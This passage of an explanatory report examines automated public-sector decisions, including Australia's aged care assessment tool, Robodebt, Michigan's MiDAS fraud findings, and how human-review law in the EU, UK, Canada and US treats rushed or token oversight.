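None of these figures is the tool's error rate, because people decide for themselves whether to ask for a review. Those who receive too much funding have no reason to ask, and those who receive too little may be too ill to write to the department within 28 days. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if the pace was similar afterwards, only around 1% of people assessed had asked for a review by March. The requests also concerned assessment organisations' decisions in general, not only funding levels.

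Reviewers may also miss the errors that assessors can't correct. If a reviewer has to apply the same Rules to the same answers, a faulty formula will produce the same level again. Many of the changes may therefore have corrected wrong answers on the form, and a decision that reviewers affirmed may still be wrong for the person.

A random sample would give a much better estimate of the error rate. Two experienced clinicians could each reassess the same 400 people without seeing the tool's result. If 10% of the classifications were wrong, the sample would put the rate between about 7% and 13%. At three hours per assessment, the work would take 2,400 hours. Comparing the two clinicians' results would also show how much experts disagree, which the government says was the problem with the old system.

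### The government's case for one formula

Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs often received vastly different outcomes, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest level at the time, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Population differences could explain part of that gap, for instance if people in remote areas apply later and in worse health, but they probably don't explain all of it. This variation is the government's best evidence for common criteria, and it is strong evidence.

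The second argument is about waste. People in the old system had accumulated about $4 billion in unspent funds. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed over-allocation and said the money could have paid for other people's care. Garbutt-Young's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* describes the sum as "wrongly allocated", but unspent money isn't proof of that, because some people may have been saving for an emergency or been unable to find a care worker. The government would need to know why the money was unspent before attributing the total to generous assessors.

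Both arguments involve people the assessor never meets, because when funding is limited, a higher level for one person can mean a longer wait for another. An assessor who sees a frail woman struggling with the stairs will want to help her, but doesn't see the people waiting in the queue. A formula at least applies the same criteria to her and to them.

Rae also said in March that waits for an assessment were consistently under a month. The audit office had put the average at 53.5 days in October 2025, when about 113,150 people were waiting. If the two figures measure the same thing, waits have fallen substantially. The drop is hard to attribute to the loss of the override, because the interview is the longest part of an assessment and the government was merging several assessment systems at around the same time.

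Rae's last argument against restoring the override was its cost. Egan reports Rae's estimate that it would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add about five months of waiting, and calls both figures unsubstantiated. If an override raised a person's funding by an assumed $10,000 a year, $6 billion would pay for that increase for 600,000 people for one year. Checking the estimate would require knowing the period it covers and the number of overrides it is based on.

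The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the minister's statement the same day that a new safeguard would probably apply only to a "small number of people". If the tool is wrong for so few, correcting their results should be inexpensive. A cost of billions implies that assessors would raise many levels, either because they are too generous, as the government fears, or because the tool underfunds many people, as its critics suspect.

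The department could run a low-cost trial in which assessors record the level they would have chosen, and why, while the tool's result still takes effect. Independent clinicians could then examine a sample of the disagreements. The department would learn how often assessors want to depart from the tool, how much their changes would cost and how many are justified, before anyone's funding changed.

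### Consistent results can still be wrong

Suppose 100 people all need level 5. Assessors using discretion put 50 of them at level 5, 25 at level 4 and 25 at level 6. A tool that puts all 100 at level 5 is more consistent and more accurate than the assessors. A tool that puts them all at level 4 is also more consistent, but it gives everyone the wrong level. The uneven approvals under the old system show that discretion produced inconsistency, but they don't show whether Australia's new tool assigns people the right level.

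Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, gave the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. The Older Persons Advocacy Network described hundreds of complaints. These examples and complaints show that the tool can fail people, but not how often it does. Home care providers also have a financial interest in higher funding levels.

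A special arrangement for people with motor neurone disease is more telling, because the government itself introduced it. A formula can do well for common kinds of frailty and badly for rare diseases, because it has little data on them. A condition that affects one applicant in 2,000 would have appeared about 11 times in the 2023 trial. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, therefore oversimplified when she argued from the arrangement that "either the IAT works, or it doesn't". An override can help the first person with a disease the formula handles badly, while an exception for a named disease helps only after someone has noticed the problem.

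Another criticism, in Aged Care Insite, is that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each were wrong 5% of the time, independently, an assessment that used all 11 would contain at least one error 43% of the time. The effect on funding is probably smaller, because assessors use only the instruments they need, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and a small error matters only when the person is close to the boundary between two levels. The article's stronger point is that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people need or what happens to them afterwards.

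### The bill, the Ombudsman and the reviews

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and accessible review. In June the government instead set aside $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that the "rapid review" of how the tool sets priorities would not include human oversight.

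The Senate passed a bill to restore the override on 2 July, with only the governing Labor Party opposed. The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) names the co-sponsors as the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and allow backdated reassessment for people assessed since 1 November 2025. An override that can only raise funding or priority can't correct the over-allocation that worries the government, and each change to a funding level would increase spending. Letting assessors lower results as well as raise them, requiring written reasons and comparing override rates between organisations would address more of the government's concerns.

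The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives and had not become law by late October. The Ombudsman's report of 26 October found that assessors still had no legal authority to replace the tool's results.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's conclusion that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The Ombudsman therefore called the tool a "technological black box", although the internal email a year earlier had said the opposite.

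In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that this work was done under previous legislation and with older versions of the tool. The investigation did not check whether the results were clinically correct, so it is much better evidence about the lack of safeguards than about how many decisions were wrong.

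The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower plan, which the government expects to start in January 2027. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae said an assessment organisation would be able to escalate a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could then use their own discretion.

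This would raise the correction rate above zero, but the cases would have to wait for someone outside the assessment organisation. If organisations escalated 1% of 200,000 assessments a year and each case took three hours, the department would need about 115 staff hours a week, or four people each spending 30 hours a week on cases. At 5%, it would need about 19 people. A strict definition of "exceptional circumstances" would keep the queue short but leave some of the errors that delegates had spotted uncorrected.

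In a November interim report, the Senate committee examining Support at Home called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The committee also linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care. The government has separately announced an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms and expects to publish the review's report in the first half of 2027, when the tool will have been setting funding levels for more than a year.

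Australia has planned a similar change for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Planners there have traditionally judged which supports are reasonable and necessary for each person. Amendments passed in 2024 provide for a budget calculated from a needs assessment by a set method, and the government later chose a structured interview called I-CAN as the assessment. As in home care, asking everyone the same questions could reduce differences between planners. If the officials who approve these budgets can order a new assessment but can't depart from the calculated amount, they will be in the same position as the aged care delegates. They will be able to have wrong answers corrected, but not a budget that is wrong because of the formula.

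## Checks that disappear when work is automated or staff are cut

In Australian home care, a delegate at least looks at each assessment before approving it. In some other services nobody looks, because the old check was only a by-product of another task. For example, a caseworker who phones a tenant about a missing payslip may learn that the tenant's partner has moved out, and so catch an error. When software takes over collecting the payslip, the agency loses that check too, even though nobody decided to remove it.

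Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office used to phone 70 of the 700 routine claimants each week about missing documents. In one call out of five, they learned something else that changed the claim, so the calls corrected 14 claims a week. The software now texts those 70 people and gets the same documents. The agency records the 175 hours it has saved, but not the 14 lost corrections, because nobody counted them. Those lost corrections would account for 14 of the 35 wrong decisions a week assumed earlier.

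Staff cuts can have the same effect without any new software. A caseworker with 20 complex claims a week instead of 12 still has to complete every file, but can skip a call that no form requires.

### What Centrelink's officers used to do

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, has compared the income people declare with tax records since 1991. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, describe how staff handled discrepancies before Robodebt. A compliance officer first asked the person for payslips. If those didn't settle the matter, the officer generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Because the law bases benefits on fortnightly income, officers could spread a year's pay evenly across the fortnights only after trying every other way to find the real figures. Centrelink had enough staff to investigate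 about 20,000 discrepancies a year.

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, automated most of this. It was a rule-based system that the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, called "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. According to the overview of the Commission's report, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the tax office's annual figure became the main evidence of income, and the recipient had to disprove it. Averaging, previously a last resort, became the default. If the recipient didn't reply, or simply confirmed the figure, the system averaged it and raised any resulting debt.

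The agency expected to make about 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the old number. If a manual inquiry took three hours (an assumed figure) and each officer had 30 hours a week for cases and 46 working weeks a year, the old caseload would have needed about 43 officers and the new one about 1,700. The government could therefore hardly have kept the manual inquiries while making that many assessments.

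### One annual income, two different people

Averaging fails when someone's pay is uneven. In an invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Two people each earn A$26,000 in a year and claim the benefit for 13 of the 26 fortnights. The first is a seasonal worker who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims only in the other half, when there is no work. The second earns A$1,000 every fortnight and hides this income from the agency.

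| | Seasonal worker | Worker who hid their pay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annual pay in tax records | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Real pay per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Benefit actually due | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt calculated by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

The seasonal worker owes nothing but gets the same bill as the person who hid their pay. A 10% penalty, which Robodebt also added to debts, would raise the bill to A$6,435. An officer with the payroll records could tell the two apart in minutes, but no calculation using only the annual income figure can.

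### Leaving the proof to the recipient

To contest a debt, people had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although Centrelink's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and many former recipients had moved and may never have received the letter. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaged earnings. By late January 2017, the agency had raised such debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

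People who did log in could be affected too. Many confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it.

Officials removed much of the human contact on purpose. The Commission found that they left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, and that reducing staff involvement was critical to the expected savings. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Ministers could therefore approve the scheme without discussing the loss of the check. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Commission's conclusion that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people of them.

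### Refunds, compensation and two recommendations

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under Robodebt, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, according to Beach's (2026) Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It later withdrew the debts and promised to refund the money, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

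On top of the refunds, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists compensation of about A$112 million paid in 2022 and another A$475 million that the court approved in June 2026. People who chose an individual assessment will start receiving payments in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began. Beach wrote that no sum could ever be adequate, and noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

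Two of the recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automated decisions:

- The government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People affected should have a clear path to review, departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and they should make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.
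- The government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and how easy the systems are to use.

Of these measures, publishing the rules would probably have done the most to prevent Robodebt, because anyone who knew the benefit law could have spotted the averaging. A path to review would help less, since it again relies on the recipient to find the error and prove it. Neither measure would require an official to contact the person before raising a debt. A less prominent recommendation, that the agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes, addresses the loss of checks more directly, because those staff are the most likely to know what else a phone call achieves.

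The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation on the legal framework that ended in January 2025. Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government still listed the framework as something it intended to develop. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill that September and complained in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the framework "still doesn't exist". The following month, the Ombudsman found that outsiders might be unable to reproduce the home care tool's results, which shows one practical effect of the delay.

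Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of Australia's most severe automated welfare penalties would resume in late October 2026. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. The employment department promised IT changes and better staff training, but advocates said it had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

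Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. Robodebt's history partly supports him, because its savings depended on leaving out the inquiries, and an agency under the same pressure to save would have the same reason to leave them out again.

### Michigan's fraud findings

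Michigan had already made a similar mistake. From October 2013, its unemployment agency used MiDAS, largely rule-based software, to decide whether people had committed benefits fraud. The agency was short of money after the 2008 recession and had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

A finding of fraud involves judging what someone intended as well as how much they earned. The MiDAS software could make that finding without any staff considering either question. The agency stopped this in August 2015 and has since required trained staff to make every fraud decision.

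The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review of the computer's decisions found that 93% were wrong. *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG* (Dale, 2023) gives the same figure and describes a $78 million replacement for the system.

The agency then began reviewing another 28,000 cases. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Someone who earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $300 a week for all 13 weeks, including those when they claimed benefits.

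The lower reversal rate may mean that staff had some part in these decisions, since the 93% covered those made by the computer. If so, their involvement reduced the number of unsound findings but still left many, probably because staff relied on the same quarterly averages. A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent, because reviewers overturned any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Even so, an agency has no basis for accusing someone of fraud if it can't show which weeks they worked.

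In August 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it was refunding more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*). An earlier lawsuit had ended that February with an agreement that, by the agency's own account, largely reflected changes it had already made (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). People waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement in a separate class action.

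### "Untenable" after cuts

In both of these cases the check disappeared as agencies introduced new software. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was giving his own view, and there is no sign that the department has adopted it as policy.

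Rojas did propose limits on AI agents, including minimal privileges and a minimal role. They should run without a person only where the agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a "demilitarised zone", a buffer between its internal systems and outside ones. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, because the giver remains responsible for what happens.

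Both men were talking mainly about security, and Rojas's limits suit that purpose because an agent with minimal privileges can do less damage if an attacker takes it over. But Robodebt did its harm with the access it was supposed to have, reading tax records and sending letters, so these limits would not have stopped it. Rojas may well be right that his department lacks the staff to supervise every automated step. That shortage is a reason to consider which steps to automate, because it doesn't make an unsupervised decision about someone's benefits any safer.

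In July 2026, Democrats in Congress were worried about staffing levels at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026). One of them, Nikki Budzinski, said some employees had reported that technologies used to process benefits claims were producing incorrect information. Officials replied that AI would not replace the people who process claims.

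That reply leaves the main question open, because a check can disappear even if no one loses their job. If the same number of processors handle twice as many claims, they have half as much time for each one. Budzinski's account is second-hand and doesn't show how common the errors are, but it suggests that some staff were still looking closely enough to find them. To settle the dispute, the VA would need to publish how long processors spend on each claim before and after automation, and error rates from a random sample of reassessed claims.

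### What automated monitoring can replace

Automated monitoring is the obvious substitute for staff who no longer look at each case, and it catches some errors better than they did. A program can examine every decision overnight and compare this week's refusals with last year's. It works well for errors that show up in data the agency already holds.

| Error | Can monitoring detect it? |
|---|---|
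| A fault fills fields with zeros, as in Allegheny County | Yes: the share of zeros jumps |
| The code departs from the published formula | Yes: a second program can recalculate every case |
| One employer appears under two names, doubling a person's income | Often: the names and amounts are similar |
| A badly worded question causes wrong refusals, as in Brazil | Partly: refusals rise, but someone has to find out why |
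| A letter goes to an old address | Partly: the person's silence is visible, the reason isn't |
| A person worked for only half the year | Not from annual data |
| A person had a good reason for not reporting income | No: somebody has to ask and then judge the answer |

Whether monitoring can detect an error depends partly on the data. Fortnightly payroll records would let a program distinguish a seasonal worker from someone who hid their pay, so better data could have prevented much of the harm from averaging. But payroll records alone can't settle judgements about a person's reasons. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which guides the drafting of Australian laws, lists whether someone has made "reasonable efforts" as an example of such a judgement. Under the old Centrelink process, an officer could add the 10% penalty only if satisfied that the person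 had no reasonable excuse for withholding or misreporting their income.

Robodebt also shows how a monitoring dashboard could have displayed reassuring figures while the scheme was failing. In 2017 the Ombudsman's office examined the calculations and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the agency held. The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reports from the same investigation that about 20% of people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing after they supplied more information, which was in line with the old manual process.

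That comparison was misleading, because under Robodebt the agency could clear only the people who replied. Suppose it writes to 1,000 people and 400 respond, the same share that made contact in the pilots. If 200 of them show that they owe nothing, the rate is 20%. If the other 600 are similar, 300 of them also owe nothing, but they get debts anyway and aren't counted in the rate. People with a good explanation may be more likely to reply, so 300 could be too high. The agency can't know unless someone traces some of the people who didn't reply.

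A better measure, such as the number of debts that relied on averaged income, would have alerted the agency to the problem. Averaging was a last resort under the manual process, but the online system used it for 76% of people. However, whoever designed that measure would have needed to know that averages were weak evidence, and the officers who used to do the inquiries knew that best.

The government also received many warnings without monitoring software. Its lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, and a tribunal rejected it as a basis for debts in many decisions. Complaints surged in December 2016, but the scheme continued until November 2019. Monitoring software would have added one more warning, which would have helped only if someone who received it had been willing and able to stop the letters.

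Newer AI systems could go further than monitoring and take over part of the inquiry. A language model could ask people which weeks they had worked, read their payslips and write to employers for any that were missing. This would bring in new facts about the person, as the officers' calls once did, and an agency might be able to afford hundreds of thousands of these inquiries a year. The model wouldn't reach people who had moved away, and an agency that treated their silence as proof of a debt would repeat Robodebt's worst mistake.

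## What the law requires of human reviewers

In the benefits office with 15 caseworkers, staff have about two minutes to check each of the software's 700 weekly decisions. Whether that satisfies the law depends on the country and the kind of software. It is also unclear how much laws requiring human review protect people. Green (2021) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that they can make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to adopt bad systems.

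The table compares five sets of rules: Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and M-25-21, a White House memorandum to US federal agencies. "Guidance" means the demand appears only in regulators' advice on the law.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK Act | Canadian directive | US memorandum |
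|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | May 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 | February 2026 | 2019, amended since | April 2025 |
| Human intervention | Before significant decisions, with exceptions | Oversight while a high-risk system is in use | On request, after a fully automated decision | Person makes the final decision at the top two of four levels | Oversight in proportion to risk |
| Competence | Guidance | Yes | Guidance | Through training | Agency assesses users |
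| Training | No | Yes | Guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Authority to override | Guidance | Yes | Guidance | At the top two levels | Power to intervene |
| Minimum time | No | No | No | No | No |
| Record of the review | No | System logs only | Guidance | System's decisions only | No |
| Do two minutes comply? | Doubtful | Arguable | Doubtful | Probably | Unclear |

### When a score is already the decision

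Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a social benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it.

When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the GDPR itself guarantees that people can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Public agencies will usually rely instead on a national law that authorises the automation, and that law has to include its own "suitable measures" to protect people. A claimant's right to human intervention is therefore less certain, and may depend on how well the national parliament drafted the benefit law.

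Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review", so an agency can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "accept" on every case. According to Green, the guidelines require reviewers to have the competence and authority to change the result, and to weigh all the relevant information. The benefits office's caseworkers have the authority, but they can hardly weigh a tenancy agreement, payslips and bank statements in two minutes.

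The Court of Justice of the EU went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Michalsons. It left the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

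A human decision at the end of the process is therefore not always enough. Polish job-centre counsellors changed only 0.58% of the computer's profiles, so by the court's reasoning the profile itself looks very much like the decision. But the ruling was about a private contract, and applying it to a public agency is an inference. The court also didn't set a percentage that counts as "draws strongly".

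Regulators enforce this rule. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly because Uber's software suspended drivers or permanently closed their accounts without human review, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. The regulator found that the suspensions and closures were fully automated, so the case gives little indication of how it would treat a decision that a person had reviewed for only two minutes.

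Article 22 of the GDPR may change. Rijo reports that the European Commission has tried to alter the article's interpretation as a prohibition. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states agreed their position on a wider set of GDPR amendments in October 2026, but still had to negotiate the amendments with the European Parliament.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

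The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires agencies to consider how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that settle whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases.

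The Act also changed the default so that an agency can fully automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the change removed people's existing right to human involvement in decisions that don't use sensitive data.

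The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, supplies much of the missing detail in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should have "discretion and authority to alter the decision", understand the system's limitations, consider the relevant data and act before the decision takes effect. This applies to every case, so spot checks are not enough. The agency should also record how the person was involved. In *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

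Under these criteria, Australia's decisions on home care funding levels would count as solely automated, even though two people handle every case. The assessor enters data, which the draft guidance does not treat as meaningful involvement. The delegate approves the resulting level but has no authority to choose another.

The benefits office would pass on authority and coverage but probably fail on considering the relevant data. It has three options:

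| Option | Staff hours a week | Position under the UK Act |
|---|---:|---|
| Two minutes on every decision | 23 | Probably still solely automated |
| Fifteen minutes on every decision | 175 | Probably meaningful involvement |
| Full automation, with a person reviewing on request | 18 | Allowed, with safeguards |

The last row uses the earlier assumption of 12 reviews a week at an hour and a half each, or 18 hours in total. If the office calls its two-minute checks meaningful, it spends more time than that and may wrongly deny claimants the safeguards. Admitting that the software decides is the lawful option that takes the least staff time, and it lets claimants know what happened, but the office then relies on them to find the errors.

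The test may not apply to some rule-based software. The ICO's draft suggests that a system doesn't make its own decision when it applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A benefits calculator with thousands of interacting rules isn't simple, but an agency could try to argue that it is exempt for the same reason.

### The AI Act's "necessary support"

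The AI Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

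These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force less than a week earlier postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

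Of the five, "necessary support" comes closest to regulating workload. A caseworker with no time to open the documents arguably lacks it. But Article 26 also preserves an agency's freedom to organise its own resources, and an understaffed agency would surely cite that. Until courts or regulators interpret "necessary support", it is unclear whether a two-minute review is lawful.

The Act also leaves out many of the most damaging systems. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which probably includes both Robodebt and the benefits office's software. The GDPR does not make this exception, because it applies to all automated processing of personal data.

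### Canada's levels and the American memorandum

In Canada, a federal department answers a questionnaire about each automated system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The level depends partly on how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the department must publish the results before using the system.

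The 2021 wording that Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" at the top two levels, where "the final decision must be made by a human". Because this requirement starts at a cut-off score, one or two answers on the questionnaire can determine whether a person has to make the decision. The government proposed changes to the directive in November 2024.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision. The directive covers rule-based systems too. Its weakness is that an officer who clicks "accept" after two minutes has still formally made the final decision.

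The American memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety (quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*). Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, and provide human oversight "commensurate with the risks" (Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says*). They had 365 days to document compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers (JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). If an agency can't adequately reduce a system's risks, it must stop using the system.

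Mondaq's list also includes the "training and assessment" of the people who operate the AI or use its output. An agency could meet that requirement by measuring whether reviewers catch errors in the time they have, or by giving them a quiz at the end of a course. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it wouldn't have applied to Michigan's automated fraud findings.

No rule in the comparison limits caseloads or sets a minimum time per case. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, includes timely review as one aim, but a timely review can still be too short. A fixed legal minimum would work badly because ten minutes, for example, is far too long for checking a date of birth and far too short for a disputed disability claim. A better rule, close to one Green proposes, would require the agency to show that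 its reviewers catch errors in the time they get.

### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned controversial American risk assessments, either those used in criminal justice or Allegheny County's child welfare score. He sorted the documents by their main requirement.

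| Main demand | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---:|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual components don't reliably help |

He compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Later studies of caseworkers and recruiters give this conclusion a good deal of support. He acknowledged counterevidence from the Allegheny hotline, where staff caught many wrong scores.

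Green's second argument is that a rule requiring human oversight can reassure the public about a system that the agency shouldn't be using. It can also shift the blame from the leaders who bought the system to the staff who operate it, much as Elish described with her moral crumple zones. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion". Police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although by his own account the software was wrong 96% of the time.

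The Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning in *State v. Loomis* (2016) was circular. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing because they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court didn't trust the score enough to allow that, it should have barred judges from using it.

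This is a convincing criticism of the court's logic, but it is harder to establish that oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse systems than they otherwise would. Green's examples show officials defending systems by pointing to human review, but not whether they would have dropped those systems without it. Testing that would mean comparing what similar agencies bought under different rules.

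### Evidence before use

Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight. He wants the agency to justify both the system and its oversight before using either.

The agency would first ask whether the system should be used for the decision at all. Some uses, such as predictive policing, may be unacceptable however accurate they are. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the system has proved in open tests. A trustworthy system can take most decisions that need little judgement. People should decide alone if the system is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless tests show that the system improves their decisions.

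If people will work with software, the agency has to test them together. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by tests with the staff who would do the job and monitoring after launch. The agency would then publish its case, which an elected body or a public consultation would have to approve. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

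The benefits office could test its reviewers fairly cheaply, for example by mixing 50 claims with known errors into 200 correct ones and giving caseworkers two minutes for each.

- Reviewing the 250 claims takes a little over eight hours.
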